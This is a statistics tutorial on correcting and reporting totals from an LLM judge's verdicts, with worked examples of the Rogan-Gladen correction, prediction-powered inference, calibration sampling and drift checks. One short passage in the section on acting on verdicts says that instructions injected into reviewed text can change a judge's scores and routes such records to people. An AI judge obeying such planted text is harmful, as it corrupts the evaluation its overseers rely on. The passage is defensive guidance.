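| Truly supported | Approved by this judge |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 91% | 91% |
| 80% | 86% |
| 60% | 77% |
| 40% | 68% |
| 0% | 50% |

The two kinds of error cancel when about 91% of the scores are supported. The approved share is too high below that point and too low above it. Lee and colleagues give the general formula for this point as (1 − specificity) divided by the sum of the two error rates.

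Judging more records doesn't remove the bias. The usual 95% interval around 1,720 approvals out of 2,000 runs from about 84.5% to 87.5%, which excludes the true 80%. A larger collection would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. When Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, such intervals almost never included the true share, except at the few true shares where the judge's errors nearly cancelled.

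High agreement with people doesn't guarantee an accurate total either. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge agrees with people on a share *r* of items, its total can be off by as much as 1 − *r*. The judge in the running example agrees with the raters on 86% of records, so its total could have been off by 14 percentage points. It is off by only 6 because its 8 wrong rejections partly offset its 20 wrong approvals.

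### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the first equation for the true share gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

```
true share = (share approved + specificity - 1)
             / (sensitivity + specificity - 1)

           = (0.86 + 0.50 - 1) / (0.95 + 0.50 - 1)
           = 0.36 / 0.45
           = 0.80
```

The team would therefore report about 1,600 supported scores instead of 1,720. With the careful judge from the first section, which has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, the same 86% would become 0.81 / 0.90 = 90%. The correction changes only the total and can't identify which roughly 200 of the 1,720 approved records are unsupported.

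The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that approves supported and unsupported labels equally often. When the true share changes, the approved share changes by J times as much. In the table above, J is 0.45, so a fall in the true share from 80% to 60% lowers the approved share by only 9 points. Dividing by 0.45 restores the full 20 points. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), where a model classified speakers at city council meetings, J was 0.719, so the correction widened the differences between cities.

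The division also magnifies errors in the measured rates. If the specificity measured in the sample had been 55% instead of 50%, the corrected share would be 82%. If only the sensitivity had been different, at 90% instead of 95%, the corrected share would be 90%. When J is close to 0, small errors like these can change the result by almost any amount, even pushing it below 0% or above 100%.

The correction is also of little use when the judge finds no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes one such batch of conversations with AI agents and concludes that only human labels can then put a limit on the true rate. The paper also warns that the error rates and the total must use the same unit. For example, a sensitivity measured per kind of failure can't correct a count of conversational turns, and one measured on single claims can't correct a count of incident reports.

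### The margin of error

The corrected share inherits uncertainty from the judge's approval rate and from both error rates. Lee and colleagues combine them in one formula:

```
variance = (A + B + C) / J^2

A = approved x (1 - approved) / number of verdicts
  = 0.86 x 0.14 / 2,000                              = 0.00006

B = (1 - true)^2 x specificity x (1 - specificity)
    / number of unsupported records in the sample
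  = 0.04 x 0.25 / 40                                 = 0.00025

C = true^2 x sensitivity x (1 - sensitivity)
    / number of supported records in the sample
  = 0.64 x 0.0475 / 160                              = 0.00019

95% margin = 1.96 x sqrt(0.00050 / 0.2025)           = 0.10
```

The corrected share is therefore 80%, plus or minus about 10 points. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from B and C, so more human labels would narrow the margin, but more verdicts would hardly help. For small samples, Lee and colleagues adjust the formula slightly, mainly by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts used to calculate each error rate. Their adjusted interval for the running example is 70% to 90%.

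A team can also get an interval by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the data at random many times and repeating the calculation each time. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian leanings in language models, redraws both the human-labelled and the judged items, so the interval reflects the uncertainty from both. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review comments made similar points. Pairs from the same scientific paper tend to resemble each other, so the researchers redrew whole papers instead of single pairs. A team with several incident reports about one accident should likewise keep them together.

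The ten-point margin has an awkward implication. The raters found 160 of the 200 sampled records supported, which is also 80%, and the margin for that figure is only 5.5 points:

```
1.96 x sqrt(0.80 x 0.20 / 200) = 0.055
```

The team would have got a more precise total by ignoring the judge.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a family of methods that combine a few human labels with many model predictions. The simplest version, the difference estimator, measures the judge's net error on the sample and subtracts it from the approved share:

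```
net error  = (20 wrong approvals - 8 wrong rejections) / 200 = 0.06
true share = 0.86 - 0.06                                     = 0.80

variance   = 0.86 x 0.14 / 2,000 + (0.14 - 0.06^2) / 200     = 0.00074
95% margin = 1.96 x sqrt(0.00074)                            = 0.053
```

The 0.14 in the variance is the judge's overall error rate. Because the difference estimator doesn't divide by J, its margin is about half that of the Rogan-Gladen correction. But it barely improves on the human labels alone, because the variance of the judge's errors, 0.136 per record, is close to the variance of the labels, 0.160. With a worse judge, the difference estimator can have a wider margin than the labels alone.

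*PPI++* (2023) addresses this by choosing how much weight to give the judge:

```
true share = share supported in the sample
             + w x (share approved in the collection
                    - share approved in the sample)
```

Setting *w* = 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts, and setting *w* = 1 gives essentially the difference estimator. The best weight depends on how closely the verdicts and the labels vary together. Here it is about 0.54, which reduces the margin to 4.8 points.

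Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that with yes-or-no verdicts a simpler calculation is just as precise in large samples. The raters considered 152 of the 172 approved records in the sample supported (88.4%) and 8 of the 28 rejected ones (28.6%). The team applies these shares to all 2,000 records:

```
0.86 x 0.884 + 0.14 x 0.286 = 0.80
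```

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.80 | ±0.055 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 0.80 | ±0.10 |
| Difference estimator | 0.80 | ±0.053 |
| Weighted estimator (PPI++) | 0.80 | ±0.048 |

The estimates all equal exactly 0.80 only because the judge happened to approve the same share of the sample as of the whole collection. The margins apply to a longer stream of incident reports from which these 2,000 are a sample. They would be slightly narrower for a team interested only in these 2,000.

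Chen and colleagues prove that, when the labelled items are a random sample of the collection, the difference estimator never has a larger variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. They also tested the methods on pairs of chatbots that people had compared by vote, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and the votes on 10% of the comparisons as the calibration set. The 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the Rogan-Gladen correction, which is almost useless for a share between 0 and 1, compared with 0.35 to 0.44 for the difference estimator and 0.27 to 0.30 for the weighted difference estimator.

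Chen and colleagues don't report intervals from the human votes alone. Each calibration set had only 41 to 49 votes, for which the standard formula gives an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. So the judges apparently added nothing to precision there, which isn't surprising because J was between 0.14 and 0.46.

### When the share of supported labels changes

The Rogan-Gladen correction has an advantage when the team reuses old labels on new data, although it has looked like a poor choice so far. Suppose a later batch of 2,000 incident reports that nobody has labelled comes in, and the judge approves 77% of the scores. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, the true share has fallen to 60%, because 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.77.

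| Method, using the old 200 labels | Estimate for the later batch | 95% interval | Assumes the same as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 | Share of supported scores |
| Weighted estimator | 0.75 | 0.70 to 0.80 | How verdicts relate to labels, including the share supported among approvals |
| Difference estimator | 0.71 | 0.66 to 0.76 | Judge's net error |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.75 | Sensitivity and specificity |

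Only the Rogan-Gladen correction gives the right answer, and its interval is the only one that contains the true value. The difference estimator subtracts the old net error of 6 points, but the net error is now 17 points because the judge has more unsupported scores to approve wrongly and fewer supported ones to reject wrongly. The weighted estimator still uses the old 88% chance that an approved score is supported, but that chance is now 74%.

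The correct estimate has a margin of error of 15 points, up from 10, because specificity matters more when more scores are unsupported. This interval reflects the real uncertainty, but it is too wide for the team to tell whether quality has fallen by 5 points or by 35.

Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the calibration set and the judged items had different true shares. The Rogan-Gladen correction stayed accurate on average, while all the other estimators were biased. They consider such differences likely, since human labels are expensive and teams often collect them once and reuse them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends mapping graded judge scores to human scores, as in the previous section, because that needs fewer labels. It measured the instability of the Rogan-Gladen correction at a J of about 0.44, almost the same as in the running example. But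 it says the correction is more robust when a team can't control where its calibration data come from.

That robustness depends on the judge's error rates staying the same within each true class, and they may change even if the judge does not. If the later batch contains more near misses, such as quotations that predict a disability, the judge may approve more than half of the unsupported scores. Lee and colleagues suggest dividing the records by a feature that affects the judge, such as length, correcting each group with its own error rates and combining the results. This works if the features that matter are known and each group has enough human labels.

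The team can't tell from the approval rate alone why it fell. If 80% of the scores were still supported but the judge's sensitivity had dropped to 84%, the judge would also approve about 77%. The team can use new human labels to distinguish the two cases. If those labels cover a random sample of the later batch, the weighted estimator becomes valid again and is the better choice.

Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, describe two further problems with the labels. The first is "double-dipping", which means using the same labels to train the model and then measure its errors. This made the intervals too narrow in their house-price example. Holding back test records, as in the previous section, prevents this for a judge. The second problem is that the missing labels may differ from the available ones in ways nobody recorded. For instance, if raters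 skip confusing incident reports, the remaining labels may be too favourable, and every method is biased, including using the human labels alone.

### When the judge improves the total

Lee and colleagues work out when their corrected estimate is more precise than the same number of human labels used alone. With a large calibration set and an unlimited number of verdicts, the condition is:

```
true x (1 - true) >= [ (1 - true) x specificity x (1 - specificity)
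                       + true x sensitivity x (1 - sensitivity) ] / J^2
```

In the running example, the left side is 0.16 and the right side is 0.43, so the human labels do better. With the same sensitivity and true share, the judge would need a specificity of about 75% for the correction to match them. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction can't do better at any true share unless both exceed about 85%. At 90% each, it does better when between 17% and 83% of the labels are supported.

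Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two chatbot answers. None met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot answers, so whether a judge meets the condition also depends on the task.

Correction can also make a good ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by win rate, using 100 random splits of the votes. Correcting Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts raised the share of splits with the correct order from 0% to 37%, but the share fell from 86% to 46% with GPT-4.1 because the calibration set was small and its random errors outweighed the judge's bias. With 40% of the votes used for calibration instead of 10%, correction raised the share from 61% to 75%.

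These comparisons concern the Rogan-Gladen correction. With a random sample, the weighted estimator should do at least as well as human labels alone, apart from the small cost of estimating the weight. Dorner and colleagues calculated how much such methods can gain:

```
largest gain = 1 / (1 - r^2)

r  correlation between verdicts and human labels
```

In the running example *r* is 0.52, so unlimited verdicts could make the 200 human labels worth at most about 274. The 2,000 actual verdicts make them worth about 265. If two raters spend three minutes each on a record, not having to label the additional 65 records saves about six and a half hours of rater time.

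Dorner and colleagues also prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method that removes the bias can improve the estimate more than doubling the number of human labels would. The intuition is that when a weaker judge marks an answer as wrong, the judge itself is often mistaken. In their experiments, larger gains were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. A judge may still help find individual bad records, but a team that only needs a total will often do nearly as well by having two careful people check a random sample.

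### Dividing human labels between the classes

The Rogan-Gladen correction needs both error rates, and a random sample may contain few unsupported records. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for how many records of each class to label:

```
unsupported / supported = (1 / share approved - 1)
                          x sqrt((1 - specificity) / (1 - sensitivity))

                        = (1 / 0.86 - 1) x sqrt(0.50 / 0.05)
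                        = 0.51
```

For 200 labels, the rule gives about 68 unsupported and 132 supported records, instead of the 40 and 160 in the random sample. This split would reduce the margin from 9.7 to 9.1 points, according to the variance formula. The rule assumes that both error rates are low. This judge's specificity doesn't meet that assumption, but the split is still close to the best possible one here. Because the rule needs estimates of the error rates, Lee and colleagues begin with a pilot of, for example, ten records from each class.

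A record's class is unknown until people have labelled it, so a team can apply the rule directly only if it has an archive of labelled records to choose from. Otherwise, it can only sample by the judge's verdict. For example, it could label 75 rejected and 125 approved records, which should yield about 68 unsupported ones. The team then has to reweight the records, as described in the section on human labels.

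After weighting, the margin of error in this example for the share of supported scores among the 2,000 would be about 5.0 points, slightly worse than the 4.8 from a plain random sample. Most of the uncertainty is about how many of the 1,720 approved scores are unsupported, and labelling more rejected records leaves fewer labels for the approved ones. A random sample is therefore a good default for estimating the total.

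### Comparing two first models

Teams often use a judge to find out which of two first models is better. Measuring the judge's error rates on one model's records and reusing them for the other can make the comparison wrong. Suppose 80% of each model's scores are supported, but the second model's quotations are more persuasive, so the judge's specificity is 40% on its records instead of 50%. The judge approves 88% of the second model's scores, and correcting that total with the first model's error rates gives 84%. The second model then appears to be 4 points better, although both models have the same share of supported scores.

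Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this kind of reuse on exam questions with known answers. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions, and a judge assessed whether their reasoning led to the correct answer. A random third of the questions served for calibration. These are the results with Mistral Large as the judge, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

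| Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Weighted estimator, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

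Gemma was the better model in biology, but the judge's raw verdicts put it well behind Qwen, and correcting both totals with shared error rates put it much further behind. The judge approved 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The shared correction divides the raw difference by J, so it magnified a gap that came from the judge. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to use, because J was only 0.09 for Gemma.

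The weighted estimator got the direction of the difference right in biology, but its interval excluded the true value. Fiedler takes this as a sign that no method is safe with such a poor judge. Chance may have contributed, since the study split the questions at random only once. An unrepresentative calibration set would affect the result with either of the study's two judges.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values with its interval. If the interval clearly excludes zero, as in biology, the team shouldn't use the same error rates for both models. Sharing error rates can still mislead when the interval includes zero, as in maths, where the shared correction confidently put the wrong model ahead. A comparison can also look right by luck. On law questions, the raw verdicts put the models' accuracy at 72% and 70% when it was really 33% and 31%,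 but the difference between them was almost exactly right.

The study covers yes-or-no verdicts and four exam subjects, so its figures may not apply to incident reports. Fiedler also points out that the two diagnostics can't detect a mismatch between a model's calibration answers and its later ones.

Dorner and colleagues describe a case in which a judge can rank models in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy. The judge marks answers by comparing them with its own, and the models are all right wherever the judge is right, differing only in how many of its mistakes they avoid. Each time a model avoids one of those mistakes, the judge marks its correct answer wrong.

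Correcting each condition separately avoids the problem with shared error rates but adds uncertainty. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), separate Rogan-Gladen corrections reduced the difference between two experimental conditions from 11.3 to 3.2 points. The main rater had found a difference of 7.0 points. The interval for the corrected difference included zero, so the paper doesn't present it as a finding.

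For two first models, the safest design is to draw a separate random sample of labels from each model's records and use the weighted estimator. A report should give the raw and corrected figures, the method, the size and source of the calibration set, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity with their intervals. For the running example, the main result could read: "The judge approved 86% of the scores. We estimate that 80% are supported (95% interval 75% to 85%)."

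### More than two classes

If the judge grades support as full, partial or none, two error rates are no longer enough. The team needs a confusion matrix, a table that gives the share of each true class that receives each verdict. The following invented matrix fits the running example, with "full" as the supported class:

| Judge's verdict | Truly full | Truly partial | Truly none |
|---|---|---|---|
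| Full | 95% | 70% | 20% |
| Partial | 4% | 25% | 30% |
| None | 1% | 5% | 50% |

Each row gives one equation, with the share of records that received that verdict on the right:

```
0.95 x full + 0.70 x partial + 0.20 x none = 0.860
0.04 x full + 0.25 x partial + 0.30 x none = 0.086
0.01 x full + 0.05 x partial + 0.50 x none = 0.054
```

The corrected totals are 1,600 full records (80%), 240 partial (12%) and 160 none (8%). The judge's original totals were 1,720, 172 and 108. With two classes, the same procedure gives the Rogan-Gladen correction.

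When a class is rare, sampling error can change the corrected total a lot. A random sample of 200 would contain only about 24 partly supported records, so the 70% in the first row could easily be off by 18 points. If the sample had given 60% in that row and 35% in the row below, the corrected number of partly supported records would fall from 240 to about 157.

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge sorting 1,000 papers into six grades, from "strong reject" to "strong accept", with 200 human labels for calibration. The judge overused the middle grades. It gave "weak accept" to 312 papers on average, when the true number was 250, and correction reduced this to 265. For "weak reject", the true number was 300, and correction changed the judge's count from 322 to 280, so the error was about as large as before but in the other direction. The corrected counts also varied much more between runs.

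Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare classes or, on an ordered scale, assuming that the judge confuses only neighbouring points. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) handles the uncertainty differently, by keeping every set of class shares compatible with the data rather than solving the equations once with estimated error rates. It proves that this gives tighter confidence regions.

When the labels come from the same collection as the total, the team doesn't need to solve the equations. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) did this for UK police incident logs. People reviewed 250 passages, and the researchers calculated how often each of the model's labels should have been a different one. They randomly relabeled all 3,850 passages at these rates, repeated the process 10,000 times, redrawing the reviews each time, and took the middle result and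 a 95% interval. The model's raw counts were too high for all four kinds of vulnerability. This is the same method as applying the sample's 88.4% and 28.6% to approvals and rejections, but with more than two classes. It also goes wrong if a later batch has a different mix of true classes.

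## Acting on verdicts and rechecking the judge over time

The corrected total is about 400 unsupported severity scores out of 2,000. To repair them, people have to read individual records, and the judge's verdicts help them decide where to start.

### What to do with each verdict

| Result of the check | Next step |
|---|---|
| Supported | The score enters the database, and people check a random sample of such scores |
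| Unsupported | A person scores the incident from the full report |
| Cannot tell | A person decides, and adds a rule if the codebook doesn't cover the case |
| Quotation not found | The first model quotes again, and the judge checks the new record |
| Contrary passage found | A person reads the record, even if the judge approved the score |
| Unreadable verdict | The program repeats the call once, then sends the record to a person |

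The text under review may also contain instructions aimed at the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) cites evidence that injected text can change a judge's scores, so records containing such instructions should go to a person whatever the verdict.

In the running example, people read the 280 rejected records. About 200 are unsupported, and the judge rejected the other 80 by mistake. To repair a record, people may choose a better quotation, change the score, or enter "not stated" if the report never mentions injuries. If they repair all 200 and leave the 80 alone, the share of supported scores rises from 80% to about 90%. The remaining 200 unsupported scores are among the 1,720 that the judge approved.

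Reviewers find errors much faster if they start with the rejected records. At three minutes per record, reading all of these takes 14 hours, and reviewers find an error about every four minutes. The approved records would take 86 hours, with an error about every 26 minutes.

The saving depends on reviewers forming their own opinions. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) cites research in which people reviewing a model's proposed decisions blindly agreed with them, even when the decisions were wrong. If reviewers accepted half of the judge's 80 wrong rejections and replaced those scores with wrong ones, the share of supported scores would reach only 88%. As with the calibration set, reviewers should therefore not see the first model's score or the verdict. Mixing approved records into the same pile also helps, because reviewers then can't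 assume that every record in it was rejected.

### Auditing the approved scores

Reading only the rejected records can't show how many errors the judge let through. The first section compared a careful judge with a lenient one, each of which approved 1,720 scores. People who read the rejected records would find almost the same thing in both cases:

| | Careful judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
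| Unsupported among the 280 rejected | 190 | 200 |
| Unsupported among the 1,720 approved | 10 | 200 |
| Expected in a random 100 of the approved | about 1 | about 12 |

A random sample of 100 approved records is enough to tell these two judges apart. If 12 of the 100 are unsupported, the 95% interval for the error rate is about 7% to 20%, or roughly 120 to 340 errors among all the approved scores. Even if people find no errors in the sample, about 50 could remain among all the approved scores.

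Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Four Ledgers, Not One Score*, show how uncertain a rate can be when many records go unread. They audited a private project in which a program had planted 69 errors in synthetic Japanese care notes. Reviewers confirmed 22 of the errors, rejected 9 and did not review the other 38. Had they reviewed all 69, the share confirmed could have been anywhere from 31.9% to 87.0%. By the same arithmetic, a team that read only the 280 rejected records would find 80 supported scores and 200 unsupported ones, so the supported share of all 2,000 could be anywhere from 4% to 90%.

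In the calibration set, which served as the first audit, 20 of the 172 approved records were unsupported. Each later batch needs its own random sample. If the errors in a sample share a feature, such as quotations that only predict a disability, people can search the approved records for it and read all the matches.

### Disagreement between models as a guide

Random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate, but reviewers find few errors per hour. Disagreement between models can point reviewers to harder records. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, cited earlier, 13 models labelled texts from 14 political science studies. For two of the studies, the researchers picked the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. Five experts, two for one study and three for the other, labelled these texts independently.

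| | Texts on which models agreed most | Texts on which models agreed least |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between experts | 93% | 60% |
| Agreement between models | 99% | 57% |

This evidence covers only 40 texts, all from the two extremes, so it doesn't show how much a mild disagreement means. But across all 14 studies, the models also disagreed much more on texts that divided the three human coders.

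The researchers suggest using disagreements between models to improve the codebook. People first code a small random sample and fix the obvious gaps in the codebook. Several models then label more texts, people read the ones the models disagree on, and the team revises the rules until clearer wording no longer settles the disputes. On one task, a clearer codebook raised agreement between the human coders from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64.

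Some records will stay ambiguous, so the paper proposes reporting the share of supported records as a range. The lower end counts every ambiguous record as unsupported, and the upper end counts them all as supported. If either verdict is defensible for 10 of the 40 unsupported records in the calibration set, the range is 80% to 85%, before accounting for sampling error.

Disagreement is a weaker guide on some other tasks. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) gave GPT-5.4-Nano five moderator roles, such as protecting free expression or preventing harm, and had each decide whether to remove 1,000 items from a hate speech collection. They tried to identify the quarter of items on which human annotators disagreed most. The split in the five votes ranked an item from that quarter above one from the rest 66% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Adding the similarity of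 the five justifications raised this to 72%. Since one model played all five roles, the votes may share the same errors.

Rerunning a single model is cheaper, but how well it works depends on the model. In *Observational Equivalence*, GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once in ten runs on 41% of the texts people disagreed about and 11% of the others. Gemma 3 27B hardly ever changed its label on either group of texts.

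Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, argues against sending people every uncertain item. A judge may be uncertain because experts disagree, which more labels can't change, or because it lacks information about what experts would say, which more labels can provide. Lail tested this on 3,113 sentence pairs, each with 100 human labels, by having the judge predict how the labels would divide. Sending people the tenth of the items where the judge seemed to lack the most information removed 15.0 units of error from the predictions, while choosing by total uncertainty removed 8.2. However, choosing the items with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3, so the more elaborate method added little in this test.

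Lail also found that the judge's stated confidence was useless for choosing items. When the judge predicted the rolls of three-sided dice, its stated confidence was 91 out of 100 when it had no information about the die, and 15 when it had a description that made its predictions almost exact.

These findings suggest reading disputed records to find gaps in the codebook, and stopping once people agree that a type of case is truly contested. A team with time to read 100 approved records could draw 50 at random and 50 from those where two or three cheap models disagree with the first model's score. The disputed half will probably contain more errors, but only the random half can be used to estimate how many remain. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), people relabelled only a subset of the test items, chosen mainly because a judge disagreed with the existing label. The paper therefore treats the corrected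 accuracy as a sensitivity analysis and not as a new accuracy figure.

### When to recalibrate

The judge's measured error rates apply only to the combination of judge, prompt, codebook and texts used to measure them. Changing any of these means recalibrating the judge, but not always collecting new human labels.

| Change | What the team needs |
|---|---|
| Judge model or version | New verdicts on the old labelled records |
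| Judge prompt, including its examples | New verdicts on labelled records that didn't guide the change |
| Codebook | New human labels wherever the changed rule applies, then new verdicts |
| Kind of text, such as another language or type of accident | A new random sample with human labels |
| First model or its prompt | A new random sample of its records with human labels |

If the team uses the Rogan-Gladen correction, it doesn't need new labels just because the share of supported scores changes, as long as the judge's error rates have stayed the same.

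**New judge versions.** In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve judges score 977 Brazilian student essays from 0 to 1,000. The judges included five pairs of older and newer models, and strictness changed in all five. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the essays 45 points higher on average than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 scored them 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. A school that switched from 4.5 to 4.6 could mistake the drop for a decline in its students' writing. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would usually detect four of the five changes, but detecting the smallest, 19 points, would take about 100 essays.

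A provider retired one of the twelve judges partway through the study. A team should record the exact version of the judge it uses, and test a replacement while the old one is still available.

The average score can hide worse problems. Zhang and Yang compared older and newer versions of three open-weight models on proposals for machine learning research, and recommend a different response to each kind of change:

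| Change | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly strictness | Qwen 3.6 gave scores about a third of a standard deviation higher than Qwen 3.5 | Recalibrate |
| Order of the items | Gemma 4 scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher than Gemma 3 | Rescore everything, or keep the old version |
| Loss of discrimination | Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score | Don't use the new version |

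Mistral Small 3.2 still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, so someone who read only the justifications would have missed the loss of spread in its scores. Rewording the prompt restored part of that spread, and the model's scores didn't lose their spread on a set of code reviews. The problem therefore depended on the task and the prompt as well as the model.

Zhang and Yang propose running a check of about 200 calls before using a new judge to score anything important. They formalised the check's thresholds after seeing much of their data, but its diagnoses also fit two later pairs of models. In the running example, the team can have the new judge label the 200 calibration records. If it approves nearly all of the 40 unsupported records, the team shouldn't use it with that prompt.

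**Changes without notice.** A provider may also update a hosted judge without telling anyone. A fall in the approval rate could then mean either that the first model's scores have got worse or that the judge has become stricter. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates these explanations by having the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled records. Changes to the first model can't affect those records, so a lasting change in the verdicts on them must come from the judge or its prompt. In Li's test, where Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system under evaluation.

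Frequent checks need a suitable statistical test. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new verdict gives chance many opportunities to trigger an alarm, and in Li's data this happened in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Li instead keeps a running total that starts at 1:

```
new total = old total x (1 + bet x (gap now - usual gap))

gap  judge's score minus the human label, rescaled to run from 0 to 1
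bet  chosen from earlier records only
```

If the judge hasn't changed, the total isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A second total with the sign reversed can detect a judge that has become stricter. With two totals, the alarm threshold rises to 40, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 5% however often the team checks. A team that checks only once per batch can use a simpler test, corrected for the number of planned checks.

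**New kinds of text.** Retesting on the fixed set can't show that an unchanged judge does worse on new material. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) studied judges that scored chatbot conversations from 1 to 5. They repeatedly tuned the judges' prompts to match human scores, then abruptly changed the mix of high-scoring and low-scoring conversations. All twelve tuned set-ups immediately lost some of their advantage over the original prompt. One Gemma 4 judge's typical error rose from 0.34 to 1.04 points, worse than with the original prompt. More tuning helped, but most set-ups didn't fully regain their earlier advantage. Recovery would probably be slower in practice, because the experiment immediately supplied a human score for every conversation.

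The team can detect this kind of change only with new human labels. Some come from the random audit of approved scores, and the rest come from the rejected records that people read anyway. The team can use these labels to re-estimate sensitivity and specificity, as long as it weights each group by its share of the batch.

### What to disclose

The care-note project that Chang and Zhu audited shows how correct arithmetic can produce a misleading accuracy figure. The software stored planted errors under the name "judgeCards", as if a judge had found them, but the project had kept no independent judge output for these notes. Reviewers confirmed 22 of the planted errors, rejected 9 and added 79 errors that they found themselves. A standard scoring program would use these counts to calculate a precision of 0.710 (the share of reported errors that are real) and a recall of 0.218 (the share of real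 errors that the judge reports), though neither figure would measure a judge's performance.

Chang and Zhu recommend keeping four separate records: the planted errors, the judge's output, people's decisions on that output, and the errors people found themselves. They would report a judge's precision or recall only under six conditions:

1. The team has saved the output of a fixed version of the judge.
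2. The judge had no access to the list of planted errors.
3. People have ruled on every finding that counts towards the score.
4. People searched for missed errors by a documented procedure.
5. The team fixed the test items in advance and used none of them to write the prompt.
6. The team has recorded which version of its rule it used to match the judge's findings with people's.

If a condition fails, the team should report the figure as "not identifiable", not as 0 or 1. In the one project Chang and Zhu studied, the software returned a perfect 1.0 whenever there was nothing to count. They can't say from one project how common such mistakes are, but the conditions are sensible for any judge.

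They also list what should accompany each score. For the specificity in the running example, the entries could be:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Producer | Judge model and version, prompt version and dates; two trained raters |
| Selection | 200 records drawn at random from 2,000 |
| Unit | One severity score with its quotations |
| Support | 40 unsupported records, of which the judge rejected 20 |
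| Matching rule | A score is supported if the raters found that the quotations fit it and no other |
| Uncertainty | 50%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 65% |
| Excluded inference | Doesn't show that approved scores are right, or how the judge will do on other texts |

A report should also state what the reviewers could see. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of social bias in chatbot conversations, annotators re-examined the cases where they had disagreed with the judge. This time they saw its label and rationale, and found many of the labels acceptable. The paper presents this as a supplementary analysis, not an independent measure of agreement.

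Finally, the report should distinguish the first model's output from the database the team publishes after corrections. For the running example, it could add to the statement in the previous section: "People read all 280 rejected records and repaired 200. We estimate that 90% of the published scores are supported (85% to 93%), assuming the reviewers made no mistakes."
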